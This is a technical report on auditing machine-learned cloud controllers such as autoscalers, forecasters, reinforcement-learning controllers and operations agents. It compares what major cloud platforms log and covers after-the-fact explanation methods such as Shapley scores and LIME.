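# Auditing machine-learned control decisions in cloud operations: what can be logged, explained and tied to written policy

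## How learned controllers run a cloud, and what an auditor asks of them

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power over a network. A company with a web shop can rent servers from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of buying them, pay for the time it uses, and add or return machines within minutes. Someone has to decide how many servers the shop needs at any given time, which of them should get the next customer's request, and whether to restart a program that has stopped responding. Engineers first made these decisions by hand and later wrote simple programs to make them. Some companies now leave some of these decisions to programs that learned from data.

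A controller is any program, learned or hand-written, that chooses an operational action of this kind. An auditor is a person who later has to establish what the controller did and on what grounds, perhaps after an outage or at a regulator's request. If engineers wrote the controller's rule, the auditor can read it. A learned controller may have no such rule, only a large set of numbers produced by training, and this causes most of the difficulty in auditing it.

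### The control loop

Controllers repeatedly measure a system, decide what to do, and act. The usual example is a room thermostat, which also opens *Controllers*, a page in the manual for Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services across many servers. Someone sets the temperature they want (the desired state). The thermostat continually measures the actual temperature (the current state) and turns the heating on or off to bring the two closer.

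In a cloud, the thing to keep at the right level is often the number of replicas, which are identical running copies of one service. Each request goes to one replica, so more replicas can serve more customers, at a higher bill. An autoscaler is a controller that changes how many servers, or how much memory and processor time, a service has. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes the standard hand-written one as it stood in version 1.36. Every 15 seconds, by default, this autoscaler reads a measurement such as processor use, averages it over the replicas, and computes

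new number of replicas = current number × (measured value ÷ target value), rounded up.

The autoscaler changes the number of replicas in proportion to the ratio of the measured value to the target, so a value twice the target doubles the number. It does nothing when the value is within 10% of the target. Engineers set a minimum and maximum number of replicas, and they can limit how fast replicas are removed, for instance to four replicas or 10% a minute, whichever is more. Before removing any, the autoscaler checks its recommendations from the past five minutes and uses the highest, so that a short lull does not reduce the service's capacity.

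This autoscaler is about as easy to audit as a controller gets, but the average it publishes isn't always the one it uses. When some replicas are starting up or have sent no measurements, it recalculates the average on cautious assumptions and acts on the result. For example, when it is about to remove replicas, it counts any that have sent no measurements as running exactly at target. Its published status still shows the original average, so an auditor who puts that number into the published formula can get a different answer from the one the autoscaler acted on.

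### Three kinds of learned controller, and where their reasons lie

The standard autoscaler reacts to load that has already arrived, and new servers take time to start. One remedy is to use a model fitted to past measurements to forecast the load, and a fixed rule to turn the forecast into a number of replicas. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a controller of this kind. According to AWS's *How predictive scaling works*, it analyses up to 14 days of measurements and produces an hourly forecast for the next 48 hours, which it updates every six hours. Customers begin in a mode that shows them the forecasts without acting on them. Once they switch the controller on, it can add servers but does not remove any when it forecasts a fall in load. To remove servers, customers need a separate reactive rule, and if two rules give different numbers, the higher number applies.

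Straesser, Grohmann and colleagues (2022), in *Why Is It Not Solved Yet?*, built a smaller version on a test cluster that mirrored an industrial partner's systems. A standard statistical model, which extrapolates a series from its recent values, predicted total processor use one minute ahead. Dividing the prediction by the target of 80% gave the number of copies to run. Over a day of typical load, this cost about 11% less than reactive scaling and caused about 4% more violations of the service level objective (SLO). The SLO, a stated target for the service, required a healthy response within 20 seconds.

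A controller that uses a forecaster makes part of its decision by formula, so an auditor can recalculate the number of replicas from the predicted load by hand. The prediction can be harder to check because it comes from a fitted model, which may have a few coefficients or a great many. Google's Autopilot, which combines moving averages with a trained recommender, also keeps the learned part inside a larger hand-built scheme.

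A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error instead of following a fixed rule, as Garí, Monge and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud*. At each step the program observes the state of the system, such as the load and the number of replicas, and takes an action, such as adding or removing a replica. It then receives a reward, a number that its designers have defined to fall when the bill rises or customers wait too long. Over many rounds the program adjusts itself to collect the most reward in the long run. It maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result is a mapping from states to actions. Researchers call that mapping a "policy", but this report calls it a "controller" to avoid confusion with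 companies' written policies, and uses "policy" only for a rule that people wrote about what a system may, must or must not do.

The reasons for such a controller's decisions lie in the weights of a neural network or, in simpler designs, in a large table of learned values. Neither contains a line that corresponds to "remove a replica when load falls below such a level". An auditor can read the reward the designers wrote, but it shows only what they wanted overall, not why the controller removed a replica at ten past three. Some of these controllers also keep learning while they run, so they change from one day to the next. Continued learning can make a large difference. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) reran a well-known autoscaler of this type in its simulator. Its cost was 204.1 units when it could keep learning and 608.9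 when they froze it.

Few auditors will encounter a learned controller soon. Khilji and colleagues write that after more than a decade of research, nobody uses reinforcement learning to run cloud services in production at scale. Asadi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers*, call its adoption negligible and blame shifting workloads, interference from the surrounding software, and late or unreliable measurements. The benefit is also in doubt. When measurements arrived ten seconds late, the learned autoscaler that Khilji and colleagues retested beat the crude threshold rule supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units, but beat an imitation of the standard Kubernetes autoscaler by only 23. It lost to that imitation in the three other conditions they tried.

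Operations agents, which are language models that investigate and change a running system through tools, have developed much faster. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways for an agent to reach the system: programming libraries, typed commands, files that declare what the infrastructure should look like, and clicks in a web portal. The paper's prototypes, built on GPT-4-generation models, often failed at multi-step jobs. Less than a year later, on 31 March 2026, AWS announced that its DevOps Agent was generally available (AWS, 2026). AWS's *Document history* shows that the agent's powers have grown quickly since then. In August the company documented actions that the agent takes at an operator's request and with the operator's approval, and on 2 December it added repair plans that the agent runs one stage at a time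 and can roll back.

Microsoft's rival product follows a fixed sequence, which Microsoft Azure's *Execute Mitigations* lists as diagnosis, choice of action, a permissions check, execution or a proposal, and a test of whether the repair worked. The manual's example begins with an alert about high memory use. The agent finds memory at 94% and no recent change to the software, retrieves a note that a restart fixed a similar fault in January, and proposes a restart. An engineer has to approve this in Review mode, while the agent goes ahead without approval in Autonomous mode. After the restart, the agent measures again and finds memory at 42%. This is the same loop a thermostat runs, with a language model in place of the formula. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, similarly argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) that putting agents on call amounts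 to using them as control-system automation, and that people find it harder to reason about a controller's behaviour as the controller grows more complex.

An operations agent's reasons lie partly in the text it generates and partly in its language model's weights. The AWS agent records every reasoning step and action in a journal and cannot alter past entries. This gives an auditor written reasons for an action, which neither a forecaster nor a reinforcement-learning controller provides. But the same weights produced both the written reasons and the action, and the written reasons may not be the ones the model acted on. Microsoft advertises that its agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and extra capacity on another, depending on the evidence. That flexibility is useful to an operator, but it leaves an auditor without a fixed rule to test the action against.

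### A web shop with 20 replicas

Suppose a web shop runs 20 replicas, and its engineers plan on each one serving 100 requests a second. A learned forecaster predicts that load will soon be 1,200 requests a second. The fixed rule divides 1,200 by 100, so the controller's output is 12 replicas, which would mean removing eight.

The company also has a written policy that the shop must never have fewer than 10 replicas and that no controller may remove more than 25% of them within ten minutes. The request for 12 meets the minimum, but it would remove eight of the 20 replicas, and the policy allows only five. The system therefore removes five, leaving 15. The load is then 1,900 requests a second.

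Real companies set limits like these. The industrial partner of Straesser and colleagues let its autoscaler remove at most two running copies of a service every five minutes and add at most five a minute. The shop's controller removed capacity based on a forecast, which Amazon's would not have done.

### Four questions about one decision

An auditor looking into the shop's afternoon might first establish what happened: which version of the controller was running, what measurements it received and when, that it requested 12 replicas, that the system settled on 15, and that five replicas actually stopped.

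The controller chose 12 replicas because the forecast was 1,200 requests a second and each replica serves 100. That calculation doesn't explain why the model forecast 1,200 on a day when 1,900 requests a second were on their way. This is harder to explain, because the auditor would have to know what in the recent measurements led the model to that forecast.

The auditor will also want to know who or what permitted the removal. In the shop, a written rule limited the removal to five replicas instead of eight, so the auditor will want to see the rule as it stood that day and the name of the person responsible for it. With an operations agent, permission may instead come from an engineer who clicked a button at four in the morning, or from a role that an administrator assigned months earlier. The Microsoft Azure agent can do whatever its account's permissions allow, apart from a few blocked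 commands such as deletions.

Last, the auditor may ask whether the decision was good, which requires a standard as well as facts. The auditor could compare the 15 replicas with the load that came, the best forecast anyone could have made from the data available at the time, or what a plain reactive autoscaler would have done, and may reach a different conclusion with each.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A complete account of the shop's afternoon may not explain the forecast, and an action can comply with every rule and still be a mistake.

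### What engineers wanted to know

Engineers who run autoscalers have already asked some of these questions. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025) lists opaque decisions as a barrier to more advanced autoscaling, because operators struggle to validate and debug decisions they cannot follow. *Hitchhiker’s Guide for Explainability in Autoscaling* (Klinaku, Speth and colleagues, 2023) gives a more direct account of what operators want, based on a workshop run by a group at the University of Stuttgart. The group showed engineers a small example application with an autoscaler, discussed its behaviour with them in half-hour sessions, and then gave them a 15-item questionnaire.

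Ten people from Germany and Switzerland took part. Most were software architects or DevOps engineers, who build software and keep it running, and most worked at companies with more than 250 employees. Nearly all had used the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, and three had also used one based on machine learning. When something puzzled them, they either had no set way of investigating or compared the measurements with the autoscaler's list of events.

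Their questions were similar. They wanted to know why the autoscaler had or had not scaled, when it had scaled, by how much, and why by that amount. Some also wanted forecasts and answers to what-if questions. They wanted this information most after a failure or a missed SLO.

The sessions yielded 34 requirements. Klinaku and colleagues list the 11 they consider most relevant and add three from an earlier thesis, whose author had interviewed five engineers at a single company. Several of the 14 cover record-keeping, requiring the autoscaler to store its input measurements as a time series, show past decisions on a timeline, and present the logs for each decision. Others require it to answer what-if questions, show which alternative decisions it could have made at a given moment, give details of failures and SLO violations, and let the engineer ask for an explanation. One requirement from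 the thesis is a manual override for particular periods or customers.

Klinaku and colleagues also expect the form of an explanation to depend on the controller. An explanation should include the threshold and the measurement that crossed it for a threshold rule, and the current rewards and penalties for a reinforcement-learning controller. A list of rewards probably would not satisfy the engineers, because it does not explain why the controller added three replicas rather than two.

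The study had only ten participants. The paper's abstract describes them as a representative sample, but its discussion of limits acknowledges that they might not be, and that the example and the questionnaire might have influenced their answers. Since most knew only rule-based autoscalers, the findings are better evidence about those than about learned ones. The participants were also operators, not auditors. Nearly all of their 14 requirements concern what happened and why, with a little on whether the decision was good. None covers which written rule allowed an action, perhaps because the people who run an autoscaler usually set its limits themselves. An outsider does not have that knowledge.

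The Stuttgart group then built a tool around the engineers' questions. Speth (2023), in *Towards a Visual Explanation System for Self-Adaptation Events on Kubernetes*, reports that the tool answered some of them satisfactorily and others only in part. It covers only reactive autoscaling and cannot show chains of cause and effect. Speth's example shows why such chains matter. Service A is overloaded and passes only some of its requests to service B, which can handle them. An autoscaler gives A more replicas, so A passes on every request, and B becomes too slow, which makes A slow again. An auditor with a perfect explanation of the decision to scale A would find nothing wrong with that decision.

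### Four views of what to do

Proposals for making learned controllers auditable take four broad approaches. The first is to record every decision, with its inputs, the controller's version, the action proposed, the action taken and the outcome, so that anyone can reconstruct it later. The second is to explain the trained model after the fact, using a separate method that estimates, for example, how much each measurement affected the forecast. The third, which is stricter, is to allow only controllers that people can read, such as a formula or a short decision tree. The fourth is to check every action against written policy before it takes effect, with the rules in a language that a machine can evaluate ("policy as code").

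## The case for recording every decision, and what cloud platforms log today

The simplest argument for recording every decision is that an auditor who examines the shop's afternoon a month later can only work with what somebody kept. Supporters can also argue that a record is better evidence than an explanation. Two auditors can agree on the recorded fact that the forecaster returned 1,200 requests a second at ten past three, even if they disagree about everything else. Any account of why it returned 1,200 is an interpretation that depends on the method used to produce it, and another method may give a different account.

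Recording also has to come first. An auditor who has the inputs and the model can later run the controller again, apply an explanation method invented since the decision, or test the action against a rule that nobody thought relevant at the time. But nobody can recover the traffic figures from the finding alone that recent traffic weighed most in the forecast. Recording also doesn't require a theory of how the controller works, so the same format will do for a formula, a neural network or a language model. And if a year of forecasts is stored with the loads that followed, an auditor can check whether a single forecast of 1,200 before a load of 1,900 was bad luck or part of a pattern.

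Somebody chose the fields in a log, and an entry may not measure what its name suggests. Google Cloud's *View cluster autoscaler events* describes a log that gives the processor "utilization" of each server the autoscaler is about to remove. The figure is the share of the processor that programs have reserved, whether or not they use it, so a server at 23% could be busy. Microsoft's autoscaler logs its own count of servers, which can be out of date for up to an hour after somebody changes the number by hand, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure Monitor autoscale*. Such entries record the information the controller had. An auditor usually wants that information, but should not mistake it for the actual state of the system.

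### What Amazon's "Cause" leaves out

When Amazon's autoscaling service changes the number of servers in a group, it logs a "scaling activity". According to AWS's *Activity*, each entry has an identifier, the group's name, start and end times, a status and some free text, including a "Cause" of at most 1,023 characters. AWS's *Verify a scaling activity for an Auto Scaling group* shows an example entry for the removal of a server. At 18:34:10 a low-load alarm triggered a named scaling rule, "changing the desired capacity from 3 to 2". Twenty-one seconds later the service took a server out of use and chose which machine to shut down.

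This is good evidence of what happened. For the shop, the text would give the change from 20 to 15, the time, the alarm and the scaling rule. It would omit the forecast of 1,200, the measurements behind it and the 12 replicas the controller requested, and the entry has no field for these or for a model's version. An auditor can therefore learn from the "Cause" that an alarm triggered the scaling rule, but not why a model forecast a lower load.

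Amazon has a related service that scales resources other than plain servers, and its log entries can be even shorter. The sample in AWS's *Scaling activities for Application Auto Scaling* contains little more than the names of an alarm and a rule, both "web-app-cpu-lt-25". A reader can guess that the alarm goes off when processor use falls below 25%, but only because an engineer picked a helpful name. When a change comes from a command instead of an alarm, AWS's samples contain the phrase "a user request" without naming the user. The log entry would presumably have the same wording if an operations agent resized the group with that command. Both services let customers view the past six weeks of scaling activity.

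### Forecasts on file

Amazon keeps its forecasts separately from its scaling history, and for longer. Customers can retrieve the predicted load, the predicted number of servers and the time of the forecast for dates up to a year back, according to AWS's *GetPredictiveScalingForecast*. After six weeks, an auditor could still retrieve the forecast, but Amazon's own history would no longer show how the autoscaler responded.

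AWS's stored forecasts contain little detail. *LoadForecast* (2026) lists a description of the measurement, a series of times and a series of values, and *CapacityForecast* lists only times and values. Neither includes a range around the values. The reply also has only one timestamp for the whole forecast, although AWS remakes its 48-hour forecast every six hours and so predicts any given hour about eight times. An auditor may be unable to tell which of the eight predictions set the capacity. AWS's *Evaluate your predictive scaling policies* says that AWS also fills in forecasts for up to two weeks before the customer created the scaling rule, so some stored forecasts were made after the hours they cover.

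According to the same manual page, Amazon's console also provides some evidence of whether a decision was good. It plots the forecast against the actual load, and the number of servers in use against the number needed to meet the target. AWS calculates the number needed as servers in use × measured value ÷ target. In the shop, 15 replicas handling 1,900 requests a second get about 126.7 each, so the formula gives 15 × 126.7 ÷ 100 = 19 replicas, four more than the shop had. But the console plots only one point an hour, so the hourly total could hide a ten-minute shortage.

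Google's log for groups of virtual machines records the forecast and the action in one entry. In an example from Google Cloud's *View autoscaler logs*, one server is running, the forecast for processor use 15 seconds ahead is 103.533%, and the target is 35%. The autoscaler calculates 1 × 103.533 ÷ 35 = 2.96 and rounds up to three servers, but the customer has set a maximum of two, so the new size is two. The entry contains all of these numbers except the 2.96, along with the name of the limit and a plain-English summary.

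For the shop, an entry like this would show a forecast of 1,200, a calculated size of 12, and a limit on removals that raised it to 15. The entry has no past measurements, model version or estimate of the forecast's uncertainty, so an auditor can't tell from it why the forecast was 1,200. The auditor also has to check the field for the autoscaler's mode, because the entry gives a "new size" even when the customer has switched the autoscaler off and nothing has changed.

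Google's fullest log is for the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which uses no machine-learned model. Google Cloud's *Collect horizontal Pod autoscaler event logs* describes one entry for each measurement and one for the final decision, every 15 seconds. Each measurement entry includes the value, the target and the age of the newest reading, which is 39.6 seconds in Google's example. It also flags any cautious adjustment for replicas that had sent no data, which the autoscaler's published status leaves out. The decision entry gives the number of replicas before and after each limit, the reason for any override, and the time the command succeeded.

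### Decisions to do nothing

Most of an autoscaler's decisions change nothing. The standard Kubernetes autoscaler makes 5,760 decisions a day, but a web shop might need only a few dozen changes. The engineers in the Stuttgart workshop also asked about the decisions that change nothing. These may matter most after an outage, because if load rose and no servers were added, the harmful decision was to leave the number of servers unchanged.

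By default, Amazon's service for other resources leaves these decisions out of the history it returns. Customers who request them also get a reason code, for example that the resource was already at its maximum or that a change would have started a cycle of adding and removing capacity. To avoid duplicates, AWS records only the first in a run of identical decisions. If a resource stayed at its maximum for three hours while its load doubled, the history would contain one entry, from the start of that period, and an auditor would need another source to see the rising load.

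Google's cluster autoscaler, which adds and removes whole servers, has log entries for failures to do either. Google Cloud calls these entries "best-effort". They do not cover every reason, each persisting reason appears only every couple of minutes, and lists stop at 50 items. Servers that stay because they are busy do not appear.

Microsoft's autoscaler logs every condition it checks, whether or not it then acts. According to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in autoscale*, one kind of entry holds the raw readings over a ten-minute window. Another holds the threshold (70% processor use in the example entry), the observed value (25%), and whether the rule fired. An auditor can use these entries to establish why the autoscaler did nothing at a given minute. However, customers have to turn this log on, as they do Google's log for the Kubernetes autoscaler. If it was off during an outage, there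 will be no entries for an auditor to examine.

### Who sent the command

One of the two records that Kubernetes itself keeps is a short message the autoscaler writes when it changes something. The sample message in Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot horizontal Pod autoscaling* gives the new size as four Pods and the reason as processor use. Kubernetes keeps these messages for one hour by default, according to its *kube-apiserver* documentation.

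The audit log lasts longer. Every command to a Kubernetes system passes through one component, the API server, and the log can show who sent each command, when, from where, and what it affected (Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists seven such questions). It can also show which access rule allowed the command. A sample entry from OKD, a community-run distribution of Kubernetes, includes both the decision to allow a request and the rule's name. This partly establishes whether an action was permitted, but a rule that lets the autoscaler change the number of replicas does not show whether removing five was within the company's limits.

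Kubernetes records none of this until an administrator supplies a file that sets what to record and in how much detail. At the "Metadata" level, the log shows that the autoscaler's account changed the shop's replica count, but it omits the body of the command, which contains the number 15. The sample file in the Kubernetes manual would log a change to an ordinary service's replica count at this level, because the change falls under the file's catch-all instruction. The sample does log the removal of each replica in full, so an auditor could at least count five removals.

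Cloud providers log management actions too. Google records the actions of its virtual-machine autoscaler in its audit log as system events. Azure's activity log has an entry for each scaling attempt, with the old and new numbers of servers and the complete scaling rules then in force. In one sample entry from Microsoft, the autoscaler was due to cut six servers to one but stopped at four, to avoid having to add servers back immediately. The entry includes both the planned and the actual number, along with the rules. To find out who set the rules, an auditor would have to look for an earlier entry in the activity log, which also covers changes to the autoscaler's settings.

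Operations agents leave traces, such as the AWS agent's journal. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) argue that governing an agent requires looking beyond its final output to behaviour such as its tool calls, the data it reads, its hand-overs to other agents and its requests for human approval. They propose routing these through a separate software layer that writes audit events, and they prototyped some of the mechanisms.

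When the separate layer of software that carries a command also logs it, an auditor can treat the entry as a record that the agent sent the command. Storing the language model's stated reasons establishes only that the model produced that text. A single trace can therefore contain both facts and interpretations, and an auditor has to distinguish between them.

| Log | What happened? | Why this action? | What permitted it? | Was it good? |
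|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS scaling activities | Yes, for six weeks | Trigger only | Name of the scaling rule | No |
| AWS stored forecasts | No | The forecast, without its grounds | No | Partly, against hourly load |
| Google Cloud virtual-machine autoscaler | Yes | Forecast and arithmetic | The limit applied | No |
| Google Cloud Kubernetes autoscaler | Yes, with decisions not to act | Measurements and most of the arithmetic | The limit applied | Partly, from later readings |
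| Microsoft autoscaler | Yes, with decisions not to act | Measurements and thresholds | Scaling rules in force | Partly, from later readings |
| Kubernetes events | Yes, for one hour | Kind of measurement | No | No |
| Kubernetes audit log | If set to enough detail | No | Account and access rule | No |
| Operations agent's trace | Yes | The agent's own account | Approvals, if logged | Only if the agent measures again |

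### What a sufficient record contains

A decision record is sufficient if someone who was not there can redo the calculation, run the same controller on the same data, and compare the decision with what followed. The table shows such a record for the shop, with the recent load, the age of the data, the version number and the forecast's range added to the example.

| Field | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
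| Input snapshot | 20 replicas; load of 1,480 requests a second, down from 1,720 half an hour earlier; a link to the stored measurements that the forecaster used |
| Data age | Newest reading 40 seconds old |
| Controller and configuration | Forecaster version 41; 100 requests a second per replica |
| Forecast | 1,200 requests a second; 90% range from 850 to 1,950 |
| Alternatives | 9 replicas for the bottom of the range, 20 for the top |
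| Action proposed | 12 replicas |
| Action taken | 15 replicas, after the written limit on removals |
| Outcome, added ten minutes later | Load of 1,900, about 127 requests a second per replica; 19 replicas needed |

The range helps the auditor judge whether the forecaster or the fixed rule was at fault. The load of 1,900 fell within the range, so any fault lay in the rule, which sized the shop for the central forecast and ignored the top of the range. Sizing for the top would have kept all 20 replicas. If the range had been 1,100 to 1,300, the auditor would have reason to suspect the forecaster instead. One record cannot show whether such ranges are reliable, so the auditor needs enough records to check whether the load falls inside a 90% range about nine times in ten.

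The input snapshot has to be a copy of what the controller received, or a link to data that nobody has since changed. Late measurements reach a monitoring system after the decision, so an auditor who looked there would see figures the controller never had. The snapshot should also mark missing readings as missing.

Microsoft already logs the equivalent of a controller's version in two services where people write the rules. In its service for running large batches of computing jobs, it logs the scaling formula alongside the result. In its virtual desktop service, it logs the configuration values in force at each evaluation. A trained model may be too large to copy into every log entry, so each entry needs a version number, and the company has to keep that version of the model. A controller that keeps learning while it runs has a new version after every update.

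The shop's forecaster and fixed rule do not compare alternatives, so in this example the entry comes from applying the rule to the two ends of the range. Some reinforcement-learning controllers compute a value for each available action, and the record can store those values. With an operations agent, the auditor has only the options the model happened to write down.

The outcome doesn't exist yet when the controller acts, so somebody has to add it later under the same identifier. They also have to decide how long to wait, since ten minutes may be too short to see customers give up and leave. Azure's logs already have an identifier that could be used for this. Microsoft tells engineers to use it to find the evaluations behind a scaling action.

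The Amazon, Google and Microsoft formats described above have no field for a forecast's range or a forecasting model's version. A company that runs its own forecaster can record both, but a customer who rents the provider's forecaster can do so only if the provider discloses them. Even a complete record does not establish whether version 41 would return 1,200 again or whether anyone has altered the entry since.

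### Volume, cost and sensitive data

According to Google Cloud's manual, two autoscalers that each watch three measurements produce eight log entries every 15 seconds, or 46,080 a day. The manual's sample entry for one measurement is a little over 1,000 characters long, so a day's entries would take up about 50 megabytes. A company with a thousand such autoscalers would write some 23 million entries a day, or roughly 25 gigabytes. Google charges its usual logging rates for them. Microsoft's *AutoscaleEvaluationsLog* describes an Azure table with one column for the size of each entry and another for whether the customer pays for it.

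A Kubernetes audit log can be even larger because it covers every command, not just scaling commands. In the manual's example, a server receives 100 requests a second and logs two stages of each, producing 200 events a second, or about 17 million a day.

High volume can also make a log incomplete. When Kubernetes sends audit events to an outside system, it buffers them by default and drops some if they arrive faster than the buffer can take them. An administrator can instead make the API server delay its response until it has processed the event. The strictest setting also rejects a command if logging fails when the command arrives. This setting comes nearest to recording every decision, but a logging failure could then stop the autoscaler from adding replicas during a surge in demand.

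Keeping only a random sample of decisions saves money, but the sample will probably omit the particular decision an auditor needs. If the shop kept one decision in a hundred, there would be a 1% chance that it had kept the one from ten past three. A sample is still good enough for general questions, such as how often the forecaster predicts too little. It would be better to keep every decision that changed something or ran into a limit, keep the rest in full for a few weeks, and then thin them out if nobody has reported a fault.

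How long operators keep audit logs is partly a matter of habit. OKD's sample settings delete audit files after two days. A US military security guide for Kubernetes, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The Kubernetes API Server audit log retention must be set* (2025), treats retention of less than 30 days as a failing.

Load figures and replica counts are mostly harmless to log, although Google Cloud still tells customers to keep confidential and personal data out of the autoscaler's fields. Audit logs need more care. For secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys, the sample file from Kubernetes limits logging to metadata so that the log does not copy their contents.

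Operations agents are the hardest case because an agent's input snapshot is everything it read, which may include error messages containing customers' details. If the company strips this material out, an auditor cannot see the evidence the agent acted on, but if the material stays in, everyone who can open the trace can read it. One compromise is to store the material separately, under tighter access, and put only a reference to it in the decision record.

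## The case for explaining the trained model after the fact

The shop's decision record contains the forecast of 1,200 requests a second and the measurements used to make it, but not the reason those measurements led to 1,200. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to supply that reason using a separate method applied after training.

Explaining a trained model after the fact leaves the model unchanged, so a company keeps whatever performance it gains from it. Companies accept learned controllers because some of them do much better than hand-written rules. *Sinan* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that divides processor time among the many small programs behind a web application. On a test version of a hotel booking site, it used 25.9% less processor capacity on average than a cautiously tuned threshold autoscaler, the only other method tested that always met the response-time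 target. On a more complicated application, a test social network, it used 59.0% less. Not every learned controller has this advantage (the reinforcement-learning autoscaler that Khilji and colleagues retested had little or none), but a company that does get such savings will not want to give them up for a controller that people can read.

Operators also need explanations because they can fix only what they understand. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* that when a neural network performs badly, engineers cannot point to the faulty part. They can change the reward and retrain it for hours or days, without knowing whether this will help. For similar reasons, *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* makes explainability a design requirement and lists auditing and debugging among its purposes.

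Meng and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "why". A machine-learning researcher may want to know which neurons respond to which inputs. An operator usually wants to know how the inputs relate to the action, and an auditor probably wants the same. The methods below all address this second question in some form.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it moved the model's output. One common way to calculate the scores comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The method adds an input to every possible combination of the other inputs, notes how much the output changes each time, and averages the changes. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring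 Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is

score of input i = (1 ÷ K) × the sum, over every combination S of the other inputs, of [v(S with i) − v(S)] ÷ C(K − 1, |S|).

K is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and C(K − 1, |S|) is the number of combinations of that size. Dividing by that number gives each combination size the same total weight.

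Suppose the shop's forecaster has two inputs, recent traffic and the calendar (the day and time).

| Inputs the forecaster has | Forecast, requests a second |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 1,500 |
| Recent traffic only | 1,300 |
| Calendar only | 1,400 |
| Both | 1,200 |

With two inputs, each score is the average of two changes. Adding recent traffic first changes the forecast by 1,300 − 1,500 = −200, and adding it after the calendar changes the forecast by 1,200 − 1,400 = −200, so its score is −200. Adding the calendar first changes the forecast by 1,400 − 1,500 = −100, and adding it after recent traffic changes the forecast by 1,200 − 1,300 = −100, so its score is −100. Shapley scores always add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline, which here is 1,200 − 1,500 = −300.

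In this example the order makes no difference, so averaging doesn't change the scores. It does when inputs interact. If the calendar alone had left the forecast at 1,500, recent traffic would have lowered it by 200 without the calendar but by 300 with it. Recent traffic would then score −250 and the calendar −50.

The auditor learns from the original scores that recent traffic accounts for two-thirds of the reduction. The record shows that load had dropped from 1,720 to 1,480 in half an hour, so the auditor could ask the engineers whether the forecaster reacts too strongly to short dips. The scores can't settle that question, and they cover only the inputs the forecaster received. If marketing had started a sale that afternoon and nobody had entered it in the calendar, the sale would have no score, even though it might be the best explanation of the error.

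Most forecasters cannot run with an input missing, so the method has to fill the gap with typical values, and the choice of values can change the scores. The number of combinations also doubles with each new input. With 20 inputs there are more than a million, so software usually tries a random sample of them.

Małota, Koperek and Funika (2023), in *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource*, applied a different method, integrated gradients, to reinforcement-learning controllers in a simulated cloud. It moves the inputs in small steps from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way. It needs access to the neural network's internals but avoids the huge number of combinations. The controllers received seven measurements, including processor use, memory use and waiting work, and could add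 or remove a small, medium or large machine, or do nothing.

One controller was clearly wrong to remove a large machine when processors were busy, jobs had waited a long time and few machines were running. The two measurements of processor use had the highest scores, so an engineer would know which inputs to investigate first. But the scores don't explain why high processor use counted in favour of removing a machine rather than against it. A second controller also removed a large machine, but when most of the available machines were running and hardly any jobs were waiting. The number of running machines had the highest score, as a sensible operator would expect.

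Małota and colleagues also averaged the size of the scores over hundreds of decisions to summarise a controller's general behaviour. The summary showed that one controller relied mainly on the share of machines running, and that the recent queue of waiting work, one of its seven inputs, had almost no influence on it. When the researchers removed that input and retrained the controller, it performed about as well as before. This is modest evidence that the scores were accurate for that input.

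### How Sinan's developers found a fault in Redis

Sinan is the best example of successful feature attribution in this field. Its neural network predicts how slow the slowest requests will be in the next second, based on recent resource use and a proposed division of processor time. A second model estimates the chance of a missed target over the next few seconds. Sinan then chooses the division that uses the least processor time among those that both models predict to be safe.

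Response times on the test social network sometimes jumped even when few people were using it, a problem nobody had planned. Searching for the cause by hand would have meant examining dozens of programs and perhaps combinations of them, so Zhang and colleagues used LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around particular cases. They took the moments when the application had missed its target. For each program, they multiplied its recent measurements by 0.5 or 0.7 and ran the neural network again to see how the prediction changed. They then fitted a linear formula to the results and used its weights to score each program's influence on the prediction.

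A copy of Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, had the highest score at 5,109.9, and the next program scored 1,609.8. The programs that used the most processor time, which an engineer might well have checked first, were not at the top. Zhang and colleagues then scored the separate measurements for Redis and found that two kinds of memory use mattered most.

With these hints, they looked at how Redis managed memory and found a setting that made it save its log to disk every minute. Each time, Redis started a new process and stopped answering requests while it copied all written memory to disk. When they turned the setting off, most of the jumps disappeared. They also retrained the model on data from the repaired application, and the score for Redis fell to 451.7.

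The method narrowed the search from dozens of programs to one, and people then found the suspect setting by reading that program's configuration. Turning the setting off established the cause. Without that experiment, the scores would have been only a good lead. The fault was also in the application, not in Sinan. Zhang and colleagues explained a prediction of slow responses, which is useful to an operator, but they did not explain why Sinan gave a program a certain amount of processor time at a certain moment, which an auditor would more often want to know.

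### Copying a controller into a decision tree

Scores show which inputs mattered but not what the controller would do if they changed. Distillation can show this by training a simpler model to copy the controller. The copy is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests whose end points, called leaves, are actions. A tree for a scaling controller might test whether the load is below 1,300, then whether it has been falling for half an hour, and end at the leaf "remove two replicas".

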